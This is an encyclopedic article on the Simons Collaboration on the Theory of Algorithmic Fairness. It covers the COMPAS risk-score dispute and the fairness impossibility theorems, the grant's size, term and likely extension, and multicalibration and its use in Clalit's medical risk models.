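# The Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness: founding, funding and history

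## The problem of fair algorithms before 2020

The Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness is a group of theoretical computer scientists directed by Omer Reingold of Stanford University. The Simons Foundation, a private funder of mathematics and basic science, announced the collaboration in June 2020. It aims to establish "firm mathematical foundations" for algorithmic fairness, according to the foundation's *Foundation Announces Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). Algorithmic fairness is the study of when algorithms' decisions or predictions treat people unfairly, and how to prevent it.

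Theoretical computer science is the mathematical study of what computers can compute, how efficiently and with what guarantees. Fairness is not an obvious subject for it, and philosophers, lawyers and economists had studied fairness for much longer. A few theorists were working on it by 2011, and many more began in 2016 because of a dispute over a single piece of software.

### The COMPAS dispute

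COMPAS is a risk assessment tool that the company Northpointe sold for use in American criminal justice. Defendants answer a questionnaire when they are booked into jail, and the software produces scores from 1 to 10, including one for the risk of recidivism, or reoffending. Officials in Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool was biased against black defendants. Its reporters had obtained the county's scores for 2013 and 2014 through a public records request, matched them to court records by name and date of birth, and checked who had a new arrest within two years, which is what "reoffending" means throughout this dispute.

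ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts errors for 7,214 people and treats medium and high scores (5 and above) as "higher risk". The false positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend but had been rated higher risk, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders who had been rated low risk. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 805 of 1,795 black defendants (45 percent) and 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23 percent) as higher risk. The false negative rate was higher for white defendants, at 48 percent, than for black defendants, at 28 percent.

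Northpointe answered that its test was unbiased because a rating was about equally accurate for both groups. ProPublica's own data support this, since 63 percent of black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants with higher-risk ratings went on to reoffend. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value, and a test has predictive parity when the share is the same for every group. A closely related property is calibration, which means that among people with a risk score of 20 percent, about 20 percent have the outcome. COMPAS scores are ranks, not percentages, so the natural check is whether black and white defendants with the same score reoffend at the same rate. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that they roughly do in the Broward data. She also found the gap in error rates at every cutoff she tried, so ProPublica's choice of where "higher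 risk" begins did not create it.

ProPublica and Northpointe had used different denominators, and neither had made an arithmetic mistake. A judge who sees a score wants to know how often people with that score reoffend, and Northpointe had built the tool to predict this equally well for both races. According to ProPublica's rejoinder, the company dismissed ProPublica's error rates as of "no practical use" to practitioners. There is some logic to that, since a judge cannot know in advance who will not reoffend. But a defendant who will not reoffend has good reason to care how often the tool gets people like him wrong. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's.

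Chouldechova quantified the defendant's complaint. If a higher-risk rating adds a fixed term to a sentence, non-reoffenders in the group with the higher false positive rate serve longer on average than non-reoffenders in the other group, by that term multiplied by the difference in the rates. With a term of twelve months and ProPublica's figures, black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants who would not have reoffended. The sentencing rule is hypothetical, but it shows why predictive parity did not settle the question of fairness.

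### Why no score could satisfy both sides

Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell, recalled in ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* that he first hoped to fix the tool. He and two colleagues downloaded the data and concluded that no one could fix it. Three other groups, working separately, reached the same conclusion within months.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered scores that are probabilities and set three conditions:

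- Calibration within groups: in each group, of the people with score v, a fraction v have the outcome.
- Balance for the negative class: people who will not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who will have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

The balance conditions extend the idea of equal false positive and false negative rates to scores. The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the two groups have the same base rate (the share of people who have the outcome) or prediction is perfect.

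The proof is short enough to give in outline. Take a group with base rate p. Let x be the average score of its members who will not reoffend and y the average score of those who will. Calibration forces the scores in the group to average out to p, so

(1 − p)x + py = p, or equivalently x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y).

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, p/(1 − p) differs too, and both groups' equations hold only when y = 1 and x = 0. Everyone who will reoffend then gets a score of 1 and everyone else gets 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and the conflict disappears. One can then give everybody the base rate as a score, although that score doesn't distinguish who will reoffend from who won't.

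Chouldechova proved a related result for yes-or-no predictions, and it is the easier one to check by hand. Write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates and PPV for the positive predictive value. Within any group,

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

This follows from counting. Suppose 50 people will reoffend in one group of 100 and 30 in another. In both groups, the tool flags 60 percent of the reoffenders, and 60 percent of the people it flags reoffend.

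| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags (60 percent) | 30 | 18 |
| Everyone the tool flags | 50 | 30 |
| Flagged, but will not reoffend | 20 | 12 |
| Will not reoffend | 50 | 70 |
| False positive rate | 20/50 = 40 percent | 12/70 = 17 percent |

The tool treats the groups identically by two measures, yet a member of group A who does not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in group B. Group A has 20 false alarms among 50 people who do not reoffend, compared with 12 among 70 in group B. Equalizing the false positive rates would require giving up one of the two equalities, for example by flagging a smaller share of group A's reoffenders or by letting a flag indicate a different likelihood of reoffending in each group.

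In Broward County the base rates were 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, so some imbalance in error rates was unavoidable once the tool had predictive parity, but there was still a choice about which errors fell on whom. If COMPAS had missed the same 28 percent of reoffenders among white defendants as among black ones, with its predictive value unchanged, the identity implies a white false positive rate of about 32 percent, compared with the 23 percent ProPublica measured. Chouldechova explored another option by reinterpreting the scores so that they were wrong equally often for both races. This gave up predictive parity, since a higher-risk rating was then right 69 percent of the time for black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants. Broward County officials told ProPublica that they had not changed how they used the scores.

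Kleinberg and his co-authors showed that even a score that only approximately meets all three conditions requires either approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction. Their theorem applies no matter how the scores are produced, so a panel of human judges estimating risks would face the same conflict. Kleinberg and his co-authors did not recommend which condition to drop.

Both sides of the dispute also used new arrests to measure reoffending, a problem the theorem does not address. In *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, a survey that grew out of a 2018 workshop of about 50 experts, Chouldechova and Roth (2020) pointed out that nobody has data on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested. They saw reason to think that arrests, especially for drug crimes, are skewed toward minorities whom the police watch more closely. If so, part of the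 gap in base rates comes from policing, and a tool could be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still overstate how much crime one group commits.

### Groups and individuals

Predictive parity and equal error rates are both forms of group fairness, which is defined by comparing averages between groups of people. These definitions are popular because they need no assumptions about the data and are easy to verify, but they offer little to any particular person. For example, a tool could have a false positive rate of 20 percent for both men and women, while every woman it wrongly flags comes from the same poor neighbourhood. The women of that neighbourhood would have a serious grievance even though the averages match.

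Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) had made this case in *Fairness Through Awareness*, five years before the COMPAS dispute. Reingold was one of the five authors. They presented the work at a theory conference in January 2012, so people usually date it to that year. They criticized statistical parity, the rule that each group should receive a given outcome at the same rate, and described several ways to obey it and still discriminate. A firm under audit can interview enough minority candidates without taking care to invite the strongest ones. It can even pick unqualified members of a group to build a case against hiring from that group later. An advertiser can show an offer to equal shares of two groups, but choose people who are likely to want it in one group and people who are not in the other.

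Their alternative was individual fairness, which requires that similar individuals receive similar treatment. To make that precise they let the decision be partly random, so that each person x gets a probability distribution over outcomes, M(x). A measure of distance, d(x, y), records how different two people are for the task at hand. The rule is fair if, for every pair of people,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

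where D is a measure of how far apart two distributions are. For a yes-or-no loan decision, with the simplest choice of D, two applicants at distance 0.1 may differ in their chance of approval by at most 10 percentage points. The randomness matters. A rule with a sharp cutoff has to separate some pair of nearly identical people, whereas probabilities can change gradually. The lender remains free to choose, among all the rules that satisfy the condition, the one that serves its interests best, and the authors showed that computers can find that rule efficiently.

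Individual fairness therefore depends on the similarity measure d, which someone has to supply. Dwork and her co-authors imagined that a regulator might impose the measure or a civil rights organisation might propose one, and that it would be public and open to revision. They noted that rough versions, such as credit scores, already exist, but admitted that justifying the availability of such a measure was among the most challenging parts of the framework. Disagreements about fairness are in large part disagreements about who counts as similar. A measure can also meet the formal requirements and still permit unfair results. If most of a minority is far from the rest of the population on the chosen scale, a lender can satisfy the condition while showing that minority an advertisement designed to drive it away. Chouldechova and Roth, writing shortly before the foundation's announcement, thought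 it still unclear whether individual fairness could be made practical.

### A field of isolated definitions

By then researchers were looking for definitions that were as practical as the group ones but offered more of the protection promised by individual ones. One result was multicalibration, which requires calibration within a very large collection of overlapping groups. Other basic questions had barely been studied. Chouldechova and Roth gave the example of an advertising auction in which each bidder behaves fairly but the ads people end up seeing may not be fair. Under the existing definitions, fairness was mostly lost when decisions were combined in this way. Nearly all the theory also concerned one-off decisions, although a college that changes its admissions rule also changes who prepares to apply. Chouldechova and Roth concluded that, despite the many papers, understanding of the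 fundamental questions was still in its infancy.

One researcher described 21 definitions of fairness in a tutorial at a 2018 conference, and more followed. In the Simons Foundation's *New Simons Collaboration Aims to Provide a Mathematical Language for Fairness*, an article from the grant's first year, Reingold argued that the field needed all of them, much as cryptography needs many notions of secrecy. He regretted that the most widely used family, group fairness, was also the weakest. The other definitions were mostly isolated from one another, and he wanted to gather them into families in which an insight about one would help with the others. He said the area felt "a little bit like cryptography in the '80s," when cryptographers had done plenty of good work but still lacked many basic notions, which they supplied within the decade. The impossibility result did not discourage him either,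 and he said that "theoreticians really love impossibilities."

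## The 2020 award: how it was made, its size, its term and its extension

Reingold wanted to gather the isolated definitions into families, which would take many people several years. The Simons Foundation already had a grant programme for projects of that size, called Simons Collaborations in Mathematics and the Physical Sciences after the division that runs it (MPS). Each grant pays a team of researchers at several institutions to work on one scientific problem under one director. The foundation's *Annual Meeting 2021* (2021), a booklet for the division's grantees, lists 16 collaborations, most of them in physics or pure mathematics, with subjects such as glass, wave turbulence and nuclear fusion. Judging by the titles, the fairness collaboration was the only one about a social problem.

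### The 2020 competition

The foundation opened the competition in the summer of 2019. The University of Cambridge's *Collaborations in mathematics and the physical sciences programme* (2019), a notice for its researchers dated 24 July, gives 3 October as the closing date. The University of Guelph's *Simons Collaboration in Mathematics and the Physical Sciences* reproduces much of the call. A prospective director first sent a letter of intent, and the foundation promised to reply by 1 December. It then asked some teams for full proposals. After reviewing these, it could invite teams to present their plans in person. It expected to make at most two awards in 2020.

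A topic had to be of fundamental scientific importance, and a significant new development had to have opened it up or given it a new direction. The questions could be conceptual, but there had to be little doubt that answering them would be a major milestone. Applicants also needed goals to measure their progress against, researchers at different career stages, and a convincing case that the foundation's support was critical. The excellence of the scientific leadership was one of the main criteria.

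Algorithmic fairness easily met the requirement of a new development, since the impossibility theorems were only three years old. It fit the milestone requirement less well, because fairness theory had no famous conjecture whose proof would mark success. In its announcement, the Simons Foundation promised a set of basic frameworks and a "much clearer and widely accepted understanding" of the field. Theorems can make a field clearer, but wide acceptance depends on lawyers, economists and companies as well as theorists.

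Under the rules, the director sets the scientific agenda, monitors progress, organizes the meetings and is the foundation's main contact. He also decides on research directions and personnel as the collaboration evolves, and can add principal investigators (PIs), the faculty researchers who are each responsible for part of the work. The PIs do the research, help the director with his duties and attend a two-day annual meeting at the foundation in New York.

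The director had to hold a tenured or equivalent post at an American or Canadian institution. PIs could work in any country and discipline but needed faculty posts at educational institutions, and for-profit institutions could not receive grant money. Researchers employed only by technology companies therefore could not be PIs, but they could attend the meetings, and many people from industry did.

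### Thirteen investigators and $2 million a year

The foundation announced the award on 18 June 2020, and funding began in January 2021, about fifteen months after the closing date for letters of intent. According to a Simons Foundation article from the grant's first year, the foundation awarded 13 PIs a total of $2 million a year for four years, extendable to seven. The annual amount was the maximum budget set in the call. A team could spend more in one year and less in another, but the four-year total could not exceed $8 million.

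Divided equally, $2 million a year is about $154,000 per PI. The universities could claim up to 20 percent for indirect costs, such as buildings and administration. That left at least $1.6 million a year for research, or about $123,000 per PI, though the team need not have divided it equally.

Grantable, a funding database, has a copy of a later call for such grants, *Simons Collaborations in Mathematics and the Physical Sciences Grant*. Under that call, each PI may take up to one month of summer salary a year. The director, but not the other PIs, may also use the grant to reduce teaching to one course a semester. The remaining money can pay for postdocs, students, visitors, travel, equipment and an administrator. The foundation pays for the annual meeting separately. If similar rules applied in 2021, most of the money probably went to people other than the PIs, especially young researchers.

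The foundation's article names five members of the collaboration: Reingold, Jon Kleinberg of Cornell, Aaron Roth of the University of Pennsylvania, Katrina Ligett of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and Guy Rothblum. Several members co-wrote the paper that introduced individual fairness. The foundation's reports on later annual meetings name two more principal investigators, Constantinos Daskalakis of MIT and Huijia (Rachel) Lin of the University of Washington. Avrim Blum of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago describes himself as a member on his home page, which he has updated for autumn 2026.

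Lin is a cryptographer best known for work on program obfuscation, which hides how software works while leaving it usable. Her presence fits the foundation's plan to bring fairness research closer to other areas of theory. It also means that some of the collaboration's prominent results are not about fairness, which matters when judging what the grant produced.

### The mission and its five harder problems

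In its announcement, the foundation traced unfairness to the data, the programmers, and their choices about which features to include and what counts as a good result. It argued that computer scientists had to join the older disciplines in studying fairness because of the scale of automated decisions, the computational difficulties they raise, and professional responsibility.

The foundation's models were fields that theory had already transformed, such as cryptography and privacy. Privacy is perhaps the most encouraging precedent. In a series of papers between 2003 and 2006, theorists developed differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that an analysis of a dataset reveals very little about any one person in it. The US Census Bureau, Google and Apple have since adopted it. But privacy researchers had one definition to work from, whereas several reasonable definitions of fairness provably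 conflict, so a single fairness guarantee seems unlikely to spread in the same way.

The announcement listed five harder problems for the project: faulty data, strategic or adversarial parties, outputs that are not binary, combinations of components that are each fair, and systems that change over time. Members were already working on several of these.

Faulty data are a problem for any bank that predicts who will repay a loan, because the bank learns only from the people it has lent to. If it wrongly refuses a whole group, it never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Ligett has shown that such a bank might benefit from exploration, which means making some loans that look risky to find out whether they are. This could also make its lending fairer, since some groups may look risky only because nobody has lent to them.

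Ligett has also studied strategic behaviour, using a model of high schools that want their students to get into college. If a school gives everyone an A, the grade tells colleges nothing, so a school does best by giving just the right number of As, and some schools are better at this than others. In the model, adding a standardized test helps colleges make more accurate decisions because it gives them information that the schools do not control. But if the test predicts college performance imperfectly, it can widen the gap between the schools, at least for some settings of the model. Ligett and her co-authors published this work in 2019, before the grant began, so it is evidence of what the members brought to the collaboration rather than a result of the funding.

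Algorithms often output numbers or ranges instead of yes or no. Suppose an algorithm recommends a dose of 27 milligrams of a drug, with a 95 percent prediction interval from 20 to 35. Across all patients, the right dose lies within the stated interval 95 percent of the time. The intervals could still always be right for one set of patients and always wrong for the other 5 percent, who might have a lot in common. False positive rates do not apply here, so theorists need other ways to express these patients' complaint.

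Fair components can combine into an unfair whole within a single organisation, as well as in an advertising auction. For example, a firm might screen CVs and then hold interviews, with 100 applicants from each of two groups. In both groups, 50 people would pass the screening and 50 would pass the interview. Each stage on its own therefore treats the groups equally on average, and an auditor who checked the stages separately would find nothing wrong. But in group A the same 50 people would pass both stages, so all 50 get offers. In group B passing one stage is unrelated to passing the other, so only about 25 get offers.

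To study systems that change over time, Kleinberg and his collaborators modelled college admissions over several generations. In the model, applicants from richer families have advantages that help them do well in college, while applicants from poorer families gain more from attending. The admissions system is designed only to maximise average college performance across all generations, with no fairness goal. It still ends up favouring poorer applicants, because their degrees raise their social position and their children then do better in college. Kleinberg called the result "socioeconomic affirmative action." No real college controls admissions for a whole society or plans generations ahead, but the model shows that a rule that looks inefficient for one year's applicants can still be the best one in the long run.

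### How the collaboration works

The members hold weekly research seminars and monthly PI meetings, and at the start they also planned to visit one another's laboratories. The grant began during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the foundation was only restarting its in-person meetings in autumn 2021. The collaboration held its first annual meeting in 2022, according to the Simons Foundation's *Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness Annual Meeting 2022*. The meeting numbers have been one behind the grant years since then.

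By 2023 the collaboration was holding different meetings for different audiences, according to the Simons Foundation's *2023 Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness Annual Meeting*. The February annual meeting was largely for outreach and included people from health care, law, philosophy and industry. The organizers planned a more technical workshop for April at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, on fairness to many groups at once and what it implies for the validity of statistical judgments. Students and postdocs were to meet in June alongside the annual Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing.

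The team also agreed to send the foundation regular status reports. Success would depend on the number of published papers and the growth of the research community, meaning more students and postdocs in theoretical computer science who study fairness, and stronger partnerships among the researchers who already do. These goals are sensible for a four-year grant to theorists and easy to count, but they are much narrower than the mission. The collaboration could meet all of them without bringing about a widely accepted understanding of fairness or making any algorithm fairer.

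Some members had early influence outside the field. Kleinberg said in the grant's first year that the impossibility theorem had appeared in policy briefs and legislative testimony. The theorem, though, was more than four years old when the funding started. Ligett was also working with legal scholars on recommendations about credit in Israel.

### Did the foundation extend the grant?

The first term ran from January 2021 to the end of 2024. Under the competition's rules, the Simons Foundation would evaluate the collaboration's scientific impact at the annual meeting in year four and could then grant three more years. At that meeting, held on 1–2 February 2024, Reingold gave a talk surveying the collaboration's research, according to the foundation's account. The foundation does not appear to have announced the result, but there is good indirect evidence that it extended the grant.

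The schedule of annual meetings is part of that evidence. The Simons Foundation's current page on the collaboration, *The Theory of Algorithmic Fairness*, lists meetings in February 2025, in February 2026 and on 4–5 February 2027. The 2025 meeting would prove little by itself because it came only weeks after the first term ended. The 2027 meeting is more than two years past that date, and in the Simons Foundation's *2027 Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness Annual Meeting* the organizers write that the collaboration "continues its mission."

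Researchers still credit the collaboration with funding their work, including in four papers from 2026. In *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (May), Huang, Morgenstern, Roth and Zhang thank it for support. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (both October) state that Roth "is supported in part" by it, and *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (November) has a similar acknowledgement.

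The award was most likely extended, and a full extension would end in December 2027. Papers often appear long after the work is done, but that cannot fully explain these acknowledgements. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* used OpenAI models from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 to explore proof strategies and draft proofs, and none of those models existed at the end of 2024. The four papers alone could reflect an unspent balance at Pennsylvania, because funders sometimes let a university spend leftover money after a grant's term, and all four seem to be linked to one PI, Roth. He is an author of the May paper, the October papers name him as the recipient, and the November paper cites a National Science Foundation grant with the same number as his. But leftover money at one university would not explain why the foundation is still hosting annual meetings for the whole collaboration.

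The Simons Foundation's *2025 Annual Meeting* (2025) includes Reingold among the Simons Investigators who received another five years of funding. This grant is separate from the collaboration's extension. The Investigators programme supports individual scientists, and the new money came from a related organisation, Simons Foundation International, so the grant is not evidence about the collaboration.

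The award that the foundation described comes to $8 million over the first four years, at $2 million a year. Seven years at that rate would come to $14 million, but this assumes that the foundation granted all three extra years and kept the same annual budget. The 2020 call set no budget for an extension.

Funding after 2027 looks unlikely. In the later call that Grantable copied, the foundation rules out funding beyond year seven. The 2020 call did not state this rule, but the foundation described the award as extendable to seven years, which suggests the same limit. Carleton University's *Simons Collaborations in Mathematics and the Physical Sciences*, a summary of the competition whose letters of intent were due in October 2026, gives the same budget and also lists an extension of up to three years. Members may still be able to apply with a different project. Under the call that Grantable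 copied, a PI on an active collaboration may join a new proposal but may not be in two funded collaborations at once.

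## Multicalibration: from a fairness definition to medical risk scores

Reingold put multicalibration first when he surveyed the collaboration's research in February 2024. By then, according to the Simons Foundation's *2024 Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness Annual Meeting*, the theory had "grown dramatically" through the PIs' joint work and become a larger research effort than the collaboration.

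Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, three years before the Simons funding began. Reingold and Rothblum were two of the paper's four authors, but the grants they acknowledged came from the US National Science Foundation and the Israel Science Foundation.

The researchers had noticed that a lender can discriminate with calibrated scores. Suppose members of a minority repay loans less often than other people. A lender could give all of them the same low score, equal to the group's overall repayment rate. The scores would be calibrated for the group, but the lender would turn away the members who were sure to repay.

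### The definition

Let xᵢ be the predicted probability for person i, and pᵢ the true probability given everything the algorithm can know about that person. Someone chooses a collection C of groups, which may overlap, and a tolerance α. For a group S and a score v, let S(v) be the members of S who have that score. The predictor is α-multicalibrated if, for every group S in C and every score v,

|v − average of pᵢ over S(v)| ≤ α.

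The full definition exempts up to a fraction α of each group, because some scores will belong to too few people to check. Nobody observes the true probabilities, so in practice one compares v with the share of people in S(v) who had the outcome.

C can be enormous because nobody has to list its groups one by one. It could contain every group defined by a combination of four attributes, such as women over 60 with diabetes who live in a particular city. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 77,520 such groups. They need not involve race or any other sensitive attribute. A richer collection gives stronger protection, but if C contained every possible group, the predictions would have to be essentially perfect, which is impossible to achieve from a small sample of data. Hébert-Johnson and her co-authors therefore limited the guarantee to groups that an algorithm could efficiently identify from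 the data.

### How the correction works

Suppose 1,000 patients have a risk score of 20 percent and 200 of them fall ill, so the score is calibrated. But 40 of those 200 belong to a subgroup of 100 patients, so the subgroup's actual rate is 40 percent, while the rate for the other 900 patients is 17.8 percent.

The algorithm looks for a group and a score where the prediction is off by more than the tolerance, then corrects those people's scores by the size of the error. Here it raises the subgroup's scores from 20 to 40 percent. The scores of the 900 patients still at 20 percent are now slightly too high, so if the tolerance is 1 percentage point, the algorithm lowers them to 17.8 percent.

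| | Score for the subgroup | Score for the other 900 | Total squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 20 percent | 20 percent | 160.0 |
| After the first correction | 40 percent | 20 percent | 156.0 |
| After the second correction | 40 percent | 17.8 percent | 155.6 |

The squared error for one patient is (yᵢ − xᵢ)², where yᵢ is 1 if the patient falls ill and 0 otherwise. Every correction lowers the total. If the algorithm adds δ to the scores of n people, the total falls by

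Σ(yᵢ − xᵢ)² − Σ(yᵢ − xᵢ − δ)² = 2δΣ(yᵢ − xᵢ) − nδ².

Since δ is the average gap between outcomes and scores, Σ(yᵢ − xᵢ) equals nδ, and the fall is nδ². For the first correction, that is 100 × 0.2² = 4.

This is also why the process stops. When groups overlap, correcting women's scores may throw off diabetics' scores, and correcting those may throw off the women's scores again. But this can't go on forever, because each step lowers the same total, which can't fall below zero. If the algorithm corrects only sets of at least 50 patients whose scores are off by more than 1 point, each step lowers the total by at least 0.005. Starting from 160, it could take at most 32,000 steps, and in this example it needs two.

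Hébert-Johnson and her co-authors proved a general bound of this kind that depends on the tolerance, the width of the score bands and the size of the smallest group, but not on the number of groups. They also showed that one can correct any existing predictor in this way with almost no loss of accuracy. Requiring equal error rates does not guarantee that accuracy will be preserved.

### What the guarantee leaves out

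Someone still has to choose the collection of groups. Multicalibration doesn't protect groups outside that collection or groups that the available data cannot identify. The basic algorithm checks the groups one at a time, so a larger collection takes longer to search. Hébert-Johnson and her co-authors proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no dramatically faster method exists for some collections.

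Multicalibration requires more data when groups are smaller. Among 50 patients whose true risk is 20 percent, chance alone typically moves the observed rate by about 6 percentage points, so an algorithm that corrects predictions for such a group is probably fitting noise. Among 5,000 patients, the typical movement is about half a point. In the original analysis, the sufficient amount of data grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it nearly triples when the size of the smallest group is halved. Users therefore set a minimum group size. In the hospital study *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, researchers corrected predictions only for groups that made up more than 0.1 percent of the sample.

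A fixed tolerance also allows proportionally larger errors for groups with lower risk. An error of 1 percentage point is small for a group with a 40 percent risk, but it is half the true figure for a group with a 2 percent risk. La Cava, Lett and Wan (2022) pointed out that doctors might learn to distrust a model's scores for the low-risk group, and proposed limiting the error as a percentage of the true risk instead.

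The impossibility theorems still apply to multicalibration, which strengthens calibration and leaves error rates unequal. Hébert-Johnson and her co-authors thought this was often right. Tay-Sachs disease, for instance, is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population, so accurate genetic predictions may produce more false positives among them. The authors did not want a company to hide the difference by lowering those predictions, but did want it to look for differences in risk within each population. They accepted that past discrimination may sometimes justify preferential treatment, and that multicalibration does not correct unfair data.

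### Heart disease, fractures and COVID-19 at Clalit

Medicine is a more favourable setting than criminal justice because a record of a broken hip is better evidence of a fracture than an arrest is of a crime. Clalit Health Services insures over half of Israel's population, about 4.5 million people, and provides most of their care. Its researchers worked with Rothblum to test the algorithm on two established risk models. The Pooled Cohort Equations, an American formula, predict cardiovascular disease, and FRAX predicts fractures caused by osteoporosis.

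In *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021) compared the two models' predictions with what later happened to Clalit's patients. They formed groups by combining age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. In a review of such methods, *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues (2026) note that the team tested the corrections on 30 percent of the data, which the algorithm had not seen, and set a minimum group size of 5,000.

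The study mainly measured the ratio between observed and predicted risk in each group, where 1 is perfect. Both models were accurate overall, with ratios of 1.01 and 0.99, but they had large errors for some groups. The ranges below come from the abstract of a December 2019 talk on the study, hosted by SlidesLive (2019), and the decreases in variance come from the published paper.

| | Cardiovascular disease | Fractures |
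| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 1,021,041 | 1,116,324 |
| Ages | 40–79 | 50–90 |
| Ratio for the middle 60 percent of groups, before | 0.81 to 1.49 | 0.87 to 1.25 |
| The same, after | 0.97 to 1.07 | 0.95 to 1.03 |
| Fall in the variance of the ratio across groups | 98.8 percent | 94.3 percent |

The corrections did not make the models worse at ranking patients by risk. The results cover more than a million people, but Tseng and her co-authors note that nobody had validated them at another institution. The study was also retrospective, so it did not measure whether better scores led to better treatment.

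Clalit used the algorithm for a different purpose early in the pandemic, when it wanted to know which members were most likely to die if they caught COVID-19 but had no records of COVID-19 patients to learn from. Barda, Riesel and colleagues (2020), in *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model*, started with a model of the risk of severe respiratory infection or sepsis, which they had trained and tested on 1,050,000 members. They then took the death rates by age and sex that China's disease control agency had published and adjusted them for differences between the Chinese and Israeli populations. Finally, the algorithm shifted the model's scores until each group's average was within 1 percentage point of its adjusted death rate.

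This achieved multiaccuracy, a weaker property than multicalibration. Multiaccuracy requires the average prediction for each group to match the group's actual outcome rate, but doesn't require predictions to match outcomes at every score. The team had also hoped to use death rates for people with particular illnesses, but doubted the quality of the Chinese data on those rates.

Clalit began using the model around mid-March 2020, just before Israel's first COVID-19 death. Care providers called members whose predicted risk of death was at least 10 percent, and Clalit texted everyone at 5 percent or more. Clalit also used the scores to help decide who got tested first and which patients doctors should reconsider for hospital admission.

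The team later checked the model on 4,179 patients diagnosed by 16 April, of whom 143 died. If one picks a patient who died and a patient who survived at random, the model gives the first a higher score about 94 percent of the time. A comparison with the criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which count anyone with at least one listed risk factor as high-risk, shows what this meant in practice:

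| | Patients flagged as high-risk | Deaths among them, as a share of all deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clalit's model, at 5 percent risk or more | 15 percent | 88 percent |
| CDC criteria | 40 percent | 98 percent |

The model let Clalit concentrate on far fewer people, but it missed about 14 more of the 143 deaths. Focusing on the smaller group makes sense if staff can telephone only some of the patients, but if the intervention is as cheap as a text message, it is better to contact more people.

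The original scores underestimated the risk of death from COVID-19, and the correction improved them markedly, but it is harder to judge how much of the improvement required the fairness algorithm. Barda and colleagues compared the corrected scores only with the uncorrected ones, and with so few groups, a simpler adjustment might have worked about as well. They considered the method's most important limitation to be that, without individual patient data, nobody could test the predictions before using them.

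The award paid for neither project. Clalit was using the COVID-19 model nine months before the funding began, and Barda and colleagues first published the heart and fracture study on 24 November 2020. The collaboration more plausibly had some influence on Clalit's later work. At the 2024 annual meeting, Ran Balicer of the Clalit Research Institute presented a self-regulation framework that Clalit applies when it introduces AI tools. According to the Simons Foundation's abstract of his talk, the collaboration's work and annual meetings had "heavily impacted" the framework. Balicer was well placed to know, though he was a guest of the collaboration. Nobody seems to have studied the framework's effect on patients.

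### What grew out of the idea

During the award, researchers found that multicalibration was useful for problems that have little to do with discrimination. Michael Kim, who helped write the original definition, presented an example at the 2022 annual meeting. Statisticians often have data on one population and want to draw conclusions about another. The usual method, propensity scoring, models how the two populations differ and reweights the data to match, which has to be redone for every new population.

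A multicalibrated predictor can avoid that work. Suppose a second town has the same kinds of patients as the earlier example, but half of them belong to the high-risk subgroup. The original score would still predict that 20 percent will fall ill. The corrected scores predict 28.9 percent, the average of 40 and 17.8. Nobody needed to know about the second town to correct them. Kim, Reingold and their co-authors called this universal adaptability. According to the Simons Foundation, their estimates were about as good as those from propensity scoring. The method works only if the groups in the collection capture how the towns differ, and if patients of the same kind face the same risk in both.

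In *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models* (2025), Kapash, Barda and colleagues, including Reingold and Balicer, tested a related prediction on real medical data. They corrected models on one population and tested them on another. One experiment simulated a change of time and place, and the other simulated a change caused by migration. On average, the corrections still reduced the groups' mean calibration error by 72 percent in the new populations. The corrections used multiaccuracy rather than multicalibration, so the weaker property may be enough for many purposes.

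Perhaps the most surprising development is the omnipredictor, a single predictor that can later be used to make good decisions under many measures of loss, even ones the developers didn't know during training. For each measure, the resulting decisions are nearly as good as those of the best rule in some benchmark class. Developers normally choose a measure of loss before training a model to minimise it, so a hospital that changes its mind about how serious a missed illness is may need a new model. Parikshit Gopalan of Apple, who surveyed the subject at the 2024 meeting, described omniprediction as closely connected to multicalibration.

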